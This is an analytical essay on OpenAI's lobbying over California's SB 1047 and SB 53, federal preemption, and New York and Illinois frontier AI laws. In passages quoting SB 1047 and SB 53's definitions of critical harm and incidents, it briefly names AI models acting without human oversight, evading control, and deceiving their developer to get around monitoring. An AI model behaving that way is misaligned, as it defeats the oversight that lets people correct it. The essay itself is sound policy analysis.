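# OpenAI on SB 1047, SB 53 and federal preemption of state AI safety laws

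## SB 1047 and OpenAI's August 2024 letter against it

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Since 2023 its executives have told American lawmakers that the most capable AI systems need regulation. In August 2024 the company opposed a California safety bill, SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should do the regulating. A year later it asked California's governor to let companies satisfy state requirements by meeting federal or European commitments, and by 2026 it was endorsing state safety laws and asking Congress to base a national law on them. Many of the arguments it made over those years had already appeared in the dispute over SB 1047.

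A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Nobody can measure a model's capability before it exists, so lawmakers usually define the category by the computing power used in training, which a developer can calculate in advance. A compute threshold is the number of arithmetic operations in training above which legal duties apply. SB 1047 set it at 10^26 operations. The smallest machine that the bill counted as a "computing cluster", running at its theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, would take just under twelve days to reach that threshold. Real training runs are slower. However, computing power is only an indirect measure of danger, and this weakness later mattered a good deal.

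A duty to disclose requires a developer to publish what it does about severe risks, whatever that is. A duty to test is stronger, because it requires the developer to look for dangerous capabilities before release, and possibly to hold the model back if it finds them. SB 1047 had both, whereas SB 53, the California law that followed in 2025, is mostly about disclosure. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, presented SB 53 as a set of transparency requirements with protection for whistleblowers.

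States can pass safety laws without waiting for Congress, and those laws generally stand where Congress has passed nothing on the subject. Under federal preemption, which rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law prevails over conflicting state law, and Congress may also bar states from regulating a subject altogether. How far preemption reaches depends on what Congress writes. Congress can set a floor, which lets states demand more than the federal rule, or a ceiling, which does not. In August 2024 Congress had passed no statute on the safety of frontier models, so there was no federal safety standard for SB 1047 to conflict with. OpenAI did not claim that there was one, and the dispute was over whether California should use its power to legislate.

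### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, which the state Senate passed in May 2024. The Assembly passed an amended version on August 28, and the Senate accepted it the next day. The provisions below come from that final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which includes some amendments from August 22, the day after OpenAI sent its letter.

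The bill covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing power for it cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. Because a model had to meet both the computing and cost thresholds, a small company could exceed the operation count without being covered if computing became cheap enough.

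The bill targeted "critical harm", which it defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does what would be a serious crime if a person did it; or other harms of comparable gravity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

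Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol. The shutdown requirement covered training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies already held by others. The protocol had to describe a testing procedure and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the full one to the attorney general on request.

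Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests. SB 1047 went much further than a disclosure law because, if an unreasonable risk remained, it barred the developer from releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

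SB 1047 would have required developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2026. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Developers could not stop employees or contractors from taking concerns to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, or punish them for it. The attorney general could sue developers that broke the law. If a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the bill's $100 million threshold, those penalties would be up to $10 million and $30 million.

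*SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, lists the changes Wiener made that month after hearing from industry, academics and open-source developers. The amendments dropped a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its main jobs to the existing Government Operations Agency. They required developers to take "reasonable care", a standard courts already apply in ordinary negligence cases, instead of providing "reasonable assurance". They removed the penalty of perjury for signing a false compliance statement. They also limited civil penalties to violations that had caused harm or threatened it imminently. Silicon Republic overstated this last change in *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), which reported that the attorney general could now sue only after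 a catastrophe. The state could also seek a penalty over an imminent threat, and a court could still order a company to stop.

The amendments kept one new body, the Board of Frontier Models, and enlarged it from five members to nine. The board would approve the agency's regulations and guidance.

### Kwon's letter and Wiener's reply

OpenAI (2024) explained its opposition in an August 21 letter to Wiener, signed by Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer. Kwon thanked Wiener's staff for several months of talks and supported the aim of developing frontier systems safely, but argued that a state was the wrong body to pursue it. Wiener replied the same day.

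Kwon was responding to the amended bill, or at least part of it. He named the attorney general's office and the Board of Frontier Models as the state bodies he objected to, and did not mention the abolished Division. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* confirms that the Board survived the August amendments, so it was fair to object to it. Kwon did not mention the other changes, including that Wiener had just narrowed the penalties and softened the standard of care, or say which further changes, if any, would have gained OpenAI's support.

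He argued mainly that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks are national security matters, and that the people who understand them work for the federal government: at the Commerce Department's standards institute and its new AI Safety Institute, on the National Security Council, and in the defense and intelligence agencies. If states tried to hire from the same small pool, he said, they would spread already scarce expertise thinner and make national policy more fragmented.

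Wiener replied that thorough testing of models would itself strengthen national security, PYMNTS reported in *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. The bill's supporters included Andrew Weber, a former US defense official. He worried about an adversary stealing a powerful system from a leading laboratory and welcomed the bill's security requirements for that reason, according to The Digital Insider's *OpenAI warns California’s AI bill threatens US innovation*. These arguments show that the bill's duties might be good for national security, but they do not quite answer Kwon's point, which was about who should enforce them.

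The bill's text is a better answer to Kwon's concern that California would take specialists from Washington. One seat on the Board was for an expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and others were for experts in AI safety and in the cybersecurity of infrastructure. State guidance and audit rules had to be consistent with those issued by the federal AI Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Developers would run the tests at their own expense and private auditors would check them, so California didn't need to hire a large staff of weapons scientists. Kwon didn't estimate how many specialists the state would have taken, but the number looks small under this design.

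The remaining part of the argument concerns lawsuits by the attorney general. If the attorney general had to show that a developer took too little care to keep its model from helping someone build a biological weapon, the evidence might be classified, and state lawyers might have no access to it. Kwon did not spell out this problem, but it is real, and putting a weapons expert on the Board only partly addresses it.

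Wiener also said that the letter did not criticize "a single provision of the bill". This is accurate for the requirements on developers, since Kwon raised no specific objection to the shutdown capability, the audits, the whistleblower rules or the tests before release. But it is wrong about enforcement, where Kwon singled out the provisions on using safety protocols to address weapons risks, the attorney general's compliance powers and the creation of the Board. According to Silicon Republic, Wiener also said that OpenAI had acknowledged the core provisions to be "reasonable and implementable". Kwon's letter contains no such concession. He endorsed only the bill's goal and the intent behind some of its provisions.

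Kwon also predicted that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He quoted Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from the state, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". Wiener called this a "tired argument" and replied that the bill would apply to any company serving Californians, wherever it had its headquarters (Fortune, 2024). A company that moved to Texas and went on selling in Los Angeles would therefore owe the same duties. Wiener's point does not rule out companies withholding models from California, though doing so would mean giving up one of the largest markets in the country. It also doesn't address the vaguer, harder-to-test worry that founders might start companies elsewhere because the climate seemed friendlier.

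There was a little evidence at the time that OpenAI meant its warning. Bloomberg's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation* reported that the company had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices because of uncertainty over regulation, citing one unnamed person familiar with its real estate plans. But Hoodline (2025) counts a 315,000-square-foot expansion in the city's Mission Bay district in 2024, in addition to a larger sublease from Uber. The lease shows that the pause, if there was one, did not last. It is weak evidence about the warning, though, because SB 1047 never took effect and so nobody found out what OpenAI would have done under it.

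Kwon next argued that the federal government was already acting on AI. He listed the voluntary safety commitments the White House had obtained from AI companies in July 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI, and international declarations from Bletchley, Seoul and the G7. OpenAI had endorsed three bills in Congress, including the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178), which would give the AI Safety Institute a statutory basis. The other two covered access to research computing and AI education. He added that a clear federal framework would help the United States stay ahead of China.

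Very little on Kwon's long list resembles SB 1047. None of the three bills, as he described them, would make a developer test a model before release or keep a dangerous one off the market. The company commitments were voluntary. The executive order did require developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the federal government, but it set no standard that a model had to meet, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Kwon also described the order inconsistently. In one passage he wrote that the White House secured the commitments and later issued the order; in another, he wrote that OpenAI "signed on to" an order that included the commitments. Companies do not sign executive orders, and conflating the order with the commitments overstates how far OpenAI had bound itself to the federal regime.

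Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter, but said that it had not done so and doubted that it would. He compared the situation to data privacy, where California had passed its own law and Californians would have had no protection if it had waited for Congress. Under section 22609, the bill would not apply to the extent that federal law preempted it, so legislators could vote for SB 1047 without opposing a later federal law. To complete his case, Kwon needed to show that, until Congress acted, a state law would do more harm than having no law. He supported this only with the predictions about talent and departures and an undeveloped remark about a "patchwork" of state laws.

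Kwon said states could write targeted rules on bias in hiring and on deepfakes, and could help build data centers and power plants. He compared AI to the telephone and the internet, which he said the federal government primarily regulates. The comparison is not especially good, because state commissions have long regulated local telephone service, and the privacy law that Wiener had just mentioned is a state law that governs internet companies. Kwon's division of labor would also have left the catastrophic risks, which he agreed were serious, to the federal government, which had not yet legislated on them.

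### The former employees and Altman's testimony

The next day William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI's technical and policy staff respectively, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of both houses of the Legislature. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024), they said they were disappointed but not surprised by the company's lobbying, and that its complaints did not seem to be in good faith.

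They made some of the same points as Wiener. They added that OpenAI had made the same threat to leave over the European Union's AI Act and had stayed. They also argued that OpenAI had already voluntarily committed to most of what SB 1047 required, in its commitments to the White House and at the Seoul summit. If so, the practical difference was that someone outside the company could check and enforce those commitments, so the burden of the work itself is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's opposition. They wrote from experience about whistleblowers, saying OpenAI had demanded that departing staff give up the right ever to criticize it or risk losing equity worth millions of dollars. They said none of the federal measures Kwon cited protected whistleblowers.

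The charge that drew most on OpenAI's own record was that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked for regulation and now opposed it "when actual regulation is on the table". In written evidence to a Senate subcommittee, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) said it was vital that companies meet safety requirements, including internal and external testing before release. He also recommended that the US government consider licensing or registration for models above a threshold of capability. He was more direct at the hearing on May 16, 2023, when Senator John Kennedy asked him for two or three concrete reforms. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the license away. He also proposed specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, and independent audits.

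On paper, this proposal was stricter than SB 1047, which had tests and audits but no license. In OpenAI's defense, Altman was asking the federal government for these rules, so a preference for federal regulation was consistent with what he had said. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono at the same hearing that he had licensing in mind for much more powerful future systems and did not think the models of 2023 needed it. But a preference for federal rules does not explain why OpenAI had stopped asking for most of them by August 2024. Kwon's letter does not call for licensing, mandatory tests or audits at any level of government, and the bills he endorsed were about institutes, research access and education.

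Kokotajlo told Fortune that the plan in 2022 had been to develop evaluations and voluntary commitments and then use them as a template for legislation, and that opposing SB 1047 was "in some sense" a betrayal of that plan (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). An OpenAI spokesperson told the magazine that the company was proud of its safety record and its scientific approach to risk, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and would keep engaging with governments. This is a thin answer to the former employees because it addresses neither the bill nor Altman's testimony.

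Anthropic, a rival developer, had named specific concerns and asked for changes. After the August amendments, it concluded that the bill was probably beneficial on balance and that compliance was feasible. Saunders and Kokotajlo quoted Anthropic's worry that Congress would not act in time, whereas Kwon had found the progress in Washington encouraging.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, as OpenAI had wanted, but mostly for two reasons that Kwon had not given. Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the compute threshold. He wrote that by looking only at the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, without considering whether the system was used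 in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. The bill let the Government Operations Agency revise the compute threshold from 2027, but the $100 million cost condition would have remained, so the agency could not have extended the bill to the small, cheap models that worried Newsom.

Newsom shared Kwon's concern about innovation. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and feared that the bill might curtail innovation that served the public. Both men also cited the federal AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks.

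Newsom disagreed with Kwon's letter on its central question, however. He wrote that he disagreed with anyone who said California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before protecting the public, and wanted enforceable consequences for bad actors. He also promised to keep working with the Legislature on the subject, and did not make that work conditional on Congress. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations.

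## The 2025 request for preemption and the letter to Newsom

After the veto, OpenAI made its case for federal rules to the White House on March 13, 2025, in response to the Trump administration's request for public ideas for an AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), writing as the company's head of global affairs, proposed that developers work with a federal office on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", giving it access to their models in return for relief from state rules.

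The office would be part of the Commerce Department, perhaps a reworked AI Safety Institute. It would test models on secure federal premises, coordinate technical standards for national security risks and pass classified threat intelligence to the companies. Participating companies would find it easier to win government contracts and would receive liability protections, including preemption of state regulations on "frontier model security". Lehane cited the vetoed SB 1047 as an example of such a regulation.

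According to a footnote in the proposal, "Federal preemption over existing or prospective state laws will require an act of Congress." The White House therefore could not deliver the main benefit Lehane wanted for companies. Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center, a libertarian research center, said the proposal confused him a little, and The Verge Today (2025) noted that it contained no national framework to replace the state laws. A company that volunteered would have escaped state safety rules without taking on federal ones, and Lehane did not say what would happen if the tests went badly or the company later pulled out.

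He was also unclear about how much state law he wanted to displace. He complained about 781 state AI bills, but the protection he specified was only from state rules on frontier model security. This narrower request fits the division of labor between Washington and the states in Kwon's 2024 letter.

That spring, Congress considered a much broader measure, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The House passed it as part of a budget bill, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The moratorium included no commitments from developers in return, not even to voluntary testing. OpenAI (2025) later cited Altman's recent testimony on Capitol Hill as part of its consistent argument for federal guidelines. As OpenAI summarized it, that testimony doesn't amount to support for the moratorium, which would have banned state laws without setting any national rules.

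The Senate vote left states free to legislate, and California was already doing so. In August, OpenAI asked California for an exchange much like the one it had proposed in March, but this version did not need an act of Congress.

### What SB 53 requires

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts on frontier models, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener's new bill, SB 53, put many of the group's recommendations into law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047. The count includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

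A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The framework must cover, among other things, how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft and manages risks from using its own models internally. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve weapons, cyberattacks or certain crimes that a model carries out without human supervision, or a model that evades control.

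All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. For example, theft of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. But a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count even if no one has been hurt, provided the deception occurs outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk.

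The whistleblower provisions protect employees who work on the risk of such incidents when they report serious dangers or violations to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously within the company. Only the attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

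SB 53 does not require companies to evaluate models to a set standard before deployment or to undergo an independent audit, and it does not let the state block a release. A company could in principle write an undemanding framework and comply with it. However, the law requires a company to carry out any test it promises in its framework.

The bill was stricter when OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for a September 11 hearing, lists the changes legislators had since made to address opponents' concerns. They dropped the independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

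### Lehane's letter of August 11

In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked Newsom to consider frontier developers compliant with state requirements "when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework" or make a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. This is substituted compliance, in which a state treats a company that meets another regime's rules as having met its own.

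Lehane's example of a parallel framework was the EU Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose models can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. His example of an agency was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had been called the AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Department renamed it in June. Either would have been enough to qualify, and OpenAI would have done so almost at once, because it had already committed to evaluations with CAISI and had announced the week before that it would sign the Code.

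Lehane called this harmonization, and said the Code already created requirements similar to many that California was considering. nomadsvagabonds, in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, objected that harmonizing two regimes means aligning their definitions and cutting duplicate paperwork while each government keeps its power to enforce. The objection is right about the wording of Lehane's request, which asked California to accept another regime in place of its own, but his complaint about duplication was reasonable. A company that has written a risk framework for the EU shouldn't have to write a different one for California just because the headings differ. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem, because it leaves the content of the framework to the developer and accepts transparency reports published as part of a larger document.

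He also argued that federal and European bodies could carry out safety reviews "that a state simply cannot do", including tests that need sensitive information and national security expertise. nomadsvagabonds conceded that California shouldn't be testing models against classified biological threats. But SB 53 never required the state to run such tests, only to receive reports and enforce promises. Independent auditors would have carried out the audits that were still in the bill in August.

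Lehane then asked the state to exempt smaller developers from rules that larger companies could more easily bear. The bill already reserved its heavier duties for companies with substantial revenue. A wider exemption would also have conflicted with the concern about small models in Newsom's veto message, and trade groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce were already criticizing SB 53 for exempting risky small developers. Nor does the argument support relief for OpenAI itself, which wrote in its summary of the letter that large firms "can absorb those costs".

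Lehane warned that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would gain from inconsistent rules that burdened their American competitors. He asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if regulations had held back California's aerospace industry. The strength of this argument depends on how heavy the burden is, which Lehane did not estimate. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, told legislators that the bill would formalize practices that many frontier developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already largely adopted. If so, the burden of complying was unlikely to decide a race with China.

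He also warned against creating a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation". CEQA is a 1970 law requiring environmental review of projects, and OpenAI blamed it in its summary for making housing dramatically harder to build. The comparison is poor because CEQA can hold up a project until a review is finished, whereas a developer under SB 53 can publish its report on the day it releases the model. Opponents of a housing project can also sue under CEQA, but only the attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalties.

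### What California would have given up

California's loss would have depended on the duty and on which of the two routes a company took. SB 53 requires companies to publish a framework and a report for each new model. Signatories of the EU Code write similar documents, but mainly for the European AI Office, and publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Under a CAISI agreement, models are tested, and the results may stay confidential. A company taking the European route would therefore have had to disclose less to Californians, and one taking the federal route might not have had to disclose anything to them.

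Companies would have sent incident reports elsewhere or not at all. The Code commits signatories to report serious incidents to the European AI Office, which has no duty to share the reports with California. A voluntary testing agreement with CAISI need not cover incidents, since CAISI would examine what a model can do before release, while the reporting duty covers what goes wrong afterwards.

On paper, whistleblowers would have lost less protection under the European route, because the Code asks signatories not to retaliate against staff who take concerns about systemic risk to the authorities. But SB 53 lets employees in California ask a state court for an order against retaliation, and requires the company to prove that it would have acted the same way anyway. Neither the Code nor a testing agreement provides that. California's other whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal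 conduct, but SB 53 also protects those who report dangers that break no law.

The largest loss would have been enforcement. Under Lehane's wording, a company had only to sign the Code, not comply with it. If a company signed and then broke its commitments, California could do nothing, and the European Commission might or might not act. A company could also meet the Code's standards for the models it offered in Europe and offer Californians models that did not meet them. CAISI is not a regulator, and a company can withdraw from a voluntary agreement with it.

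In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's response that the safeguards in question weren't required because its tests had not shown that the model could act autonomously over long periods. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on proxies. Whether or not OpenAI had broken the law, California's attorney general had the power to investigate whether it had followed its own framework. Under the arrangement Lehane had proposed, OpenAI's signature on the Code would have been enough to satisfy California's requirements.

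Lehane could have made a better case for OpenAI's view. SB 53 makes companies describe their testing, whereas CAISI tests models itself, with access to expertise that California lacks. The EU Code goes further than SB 53 in some ways, since it commits signatories to evaluate their models and often to bring in outside evaluators. If a state exemption persuaded more developers to join these programs, more models might be seriously examined before release. California might reasonably have given up some disclosure in exchange. But it would have needed to make the exemption depend on what companies did after signing, and Lehane's letter contains no such condition.

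SB 53, as enacted, allows developers to follow a federal standard for incident reports instead of California's if the Office of Emergency Services has designated one. The Office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard violates California law if it then fails to follow it. The Office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard later becomes too weak.

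This is also substituted compliance, but it is much narrower than Lehane had requested. It applies only to incident reporting and leaves the duties to publish frameworks and protect whistleblowers unchanged. It doesn't cover the EU Code, which isn't federal, or a private agreement with CAISI, which isn't a law, regulation or guidance document. California does give up a guarantee that it will receive the reports, because the federal standard need not require companies to send them to the state.

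Another clause may help companies that work with CAISI. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal body. If a testing agreement counts as a contract and forbids a company from disclosing certain results, the company could presumably leave them out of its public report, though it would still have to comply with the rest of the law.

### Whether OpenAI opposed the bill

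Lehane wrote about state requirements in general and never named SB 53, although it was the obvious subject of his letter. AI News reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, called the letter "filled with misleading garbage about SB 53 and AI policy generally".

Later accounts disagree about whether OpenAI opposed the bill. GovTech counted OpenAI and Meta among the bill's "largest and most vocal opponents". Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, reported in *California enacts 1st US law requiring AI safety disclosures* that neither company had publicly opposed it. Kwon said in October that OpenAI "did not oppose SB53" and had only commented on harmonizing it with other standards.

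The Legislature's records back up Kwon on the formal point. The Assembly committee's analysis lists Anthropic as a supporter of the bill, the Chamber of Progress as an opponent, and the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet as opposed unless legislators amended it. OpenAI is not in any of these groups, nor is it on either side in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), which used positions verified on September 9.

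These lists record formal positions, and a company can lobby against a bill without registering one. OpenAI was not a registered opponent of SB 53, but it asked the governor for an exemption that would have released it from the bill's requirements. "Comments for harmonization" is too mild a description of that request. OpenAI was not a supporter either, and did not endorse the bill before Newsom signed it. Anthropic also preferred federal rules but did endorse it, explaining that advances in powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

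The Assembly passed the bill 45 to 7 on September 12, and the Senate accepted the amended version 29 to 8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on September 29. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he defended California's role "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". OpenAI said it was pleased that California had "created a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", Fortune (2025) reported. Lehane later wrote that OpenAI had "worked to improve" SB 53, and pointed to the bill's clearer path to federal standards. The incident-reporting route fits that description, though the Assembly committee's list of changes credits none of them to a particular company.

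### The subpoena to Nathan Calvin

Lehane's claim helped persuade Nathan Calvin to speak publicly. Calvin was by then general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time employees and one of SB 53's sponsors. In August, while the bill was still before the Legislature, a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinnertime with a subpoena from OpenAI. Krietzberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* that there were two subpoenas, one addressed to Encode and one to Calvin.

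OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its litigation with Elon Musk, a co-founder who was suing over the company's departure from its nonprofit mission. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Calvin waited until Newsom had signed SB 53, then on October 10 accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. He said that Musk did not fund Encode and had nothing to do with the bill. Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that Encode had refused to hand over any documents and had heard nothing since.

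Kwon replied the same day that subpoenas were a routine step in litigation. He said that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether the group was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. He added that deputies often work part-time serving legal papers, and that he understood the server had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

Kwon also published the list of documents OpenAI had requested, which thezvi reproduced in *OpenAI #15*. Most of the nine requests concern Musk, his companies or his bid for OpenAI, which supports Kwon's account. The seventh, however, is for "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", including any that involved Musk. A lawyer looking for Musk's influence on the bill could have requested only the documents that involved him. As written, the request covered Calvin's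 private discussions with legislators about a bill that would regulate OpenAI.

Kwon said that "all" was standard language, which lawyers on both sides then negotiate to narrow. That plausibly explains why the request was so broad, and nothing in the list proves that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone. But he also said that OpenAI had been asking for some time who was funding Encode's work on "both this lawsuit and SB53". This is hard to reconcile with his statement, in the same reply, that the matter was "not about opposition to regulation or SB53".

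Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, received a similar subpoena. As Kwon pointed out, it did not mention SB 53, but it asked for documents about OpenAI's governance and investors. Johnston said he was not involved in Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI's lawyers thus seem to have been at least as concerned with the company's restructuring as with the California bill. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great". He thought the company had good reason to defend itself against Musk, but said that on something like SB 53 there were "so many ways to engage productively".

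## State laws as the model for a federal law

After Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI still wanted one national standard for frontier safety but had no obvious way to get it. The Senate had rejected the moratorium on state AI laws, and the technology industry then spent most of a year pressing Congress to block those laws some other way. By May 2026 that campaign was failing, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*.

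President Trump had meanwhile tried to act without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS. But an executive order cannot preempt state law by itself, and Congress had passed no frontier safety law that SB 53 could conflict with. In March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a preemption statute.

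### Reverse federalism

Chris Lehane called OpenAI's alternative "reverse federalism". A few large states would first pass frontier safety laws with the same definitions and duties. A company that sells one model nationwide will usually follow one set of procedures, so these laws would work much like a national rule even if most states did nothing. Lehane told Politico that the states would "mirror each other to de facto create a national standard". Congress would then adopt the shared content in a federal law that would displace the state laws. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (July 15, 2026), Lehane added a stage in which the American standard becomes the basis for an international one.

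He reasoned that California, New York and Illinois would have regulated AI anyway, so OpenAI could only influence how they did it. He modeled the plan on data privacy, where technology lobbyists had secured nearly identical laws in statehouses across the country. The precedent is awkward because Congress never passed a federal privacy law. Wiener had used the same example in 2024 to argue that California shouldn't wait for the federal government.

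This was a large change from Kwon's 2024 letter, which had left catastrophic risks to the federal government. Lehane kept part of that position, writing that states should not manage major national security risks or conduct highly technical reviews, work that federal experts with classified access could do better. He wanted states instead to require public safety frameworks with risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits, and to add little else, for fear of "policy creep". He still called the states laboratories of democracy, but in areas such as youth protection and energy policy. A state frontier safety law stricter than Illinois's would go against his plan.

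### New York and Illinois

New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, its sponsor, Assembly member Alex Bores, wrote that AI labs needed to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. The final law kept the safety plan and disclosure requirements, but CSIS found that it dropped the third-party review and whistleblower protections.

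Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, took most of their definitions and duties from SB 53.

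Nathan Calvin told Politico that OpenAI had watered down the Act, largely by pressing Hochul to align it with California's law. Lehane said he and his colleagues had been particularly successful in shaping both states' laws through their governors. Lehane's claim goes well beyond Kwon's statement the previous October that OpenAI had only commented on harmonizing SB 53 with other standards. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one stakeholder had engineered the governor's decisions, and Hochul's office did not respond. Lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their influence, so it is hard to know how much OpenAI changed the laws. But Lehane and Calvin agree it had an effect in New York, and the Act's final text resembles California's law.

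OpenAI backed two very different bills in Illinois in the same spring. The first, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms". The bill defined these as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused through weapons of mass destruction or certain crimes by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. A developer would be protected if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published and followed a safety protocol, and had published a transparency report.

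People can normally sue a company for negligence if its carelessness injures them. SB 3444 would have removed that right only for the largest disasters, such as those that injured 100 or more people, and only if the developer met the bill's conditions.

The bill also revived the exchange Lehane had proposed to Newsom by letting a developer with its own protocol satisfy the publication conditions if it agreed to be bound by the EU Code or made a testing agreement with a federal agency. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) quoted OpenAI spokesperson Jamie Radice as saying the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

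In May OpenAI endorsed SB 315, which combines duties like those in SB 53 with an annual independent audit. The endorsement was a concession, since neither California nor New York had kept an audit requirement. Calvin, who had expected the company to push for a version without audits, told Politico that he was pleasantly surprised. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, saying that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", the Daily Herald reported.

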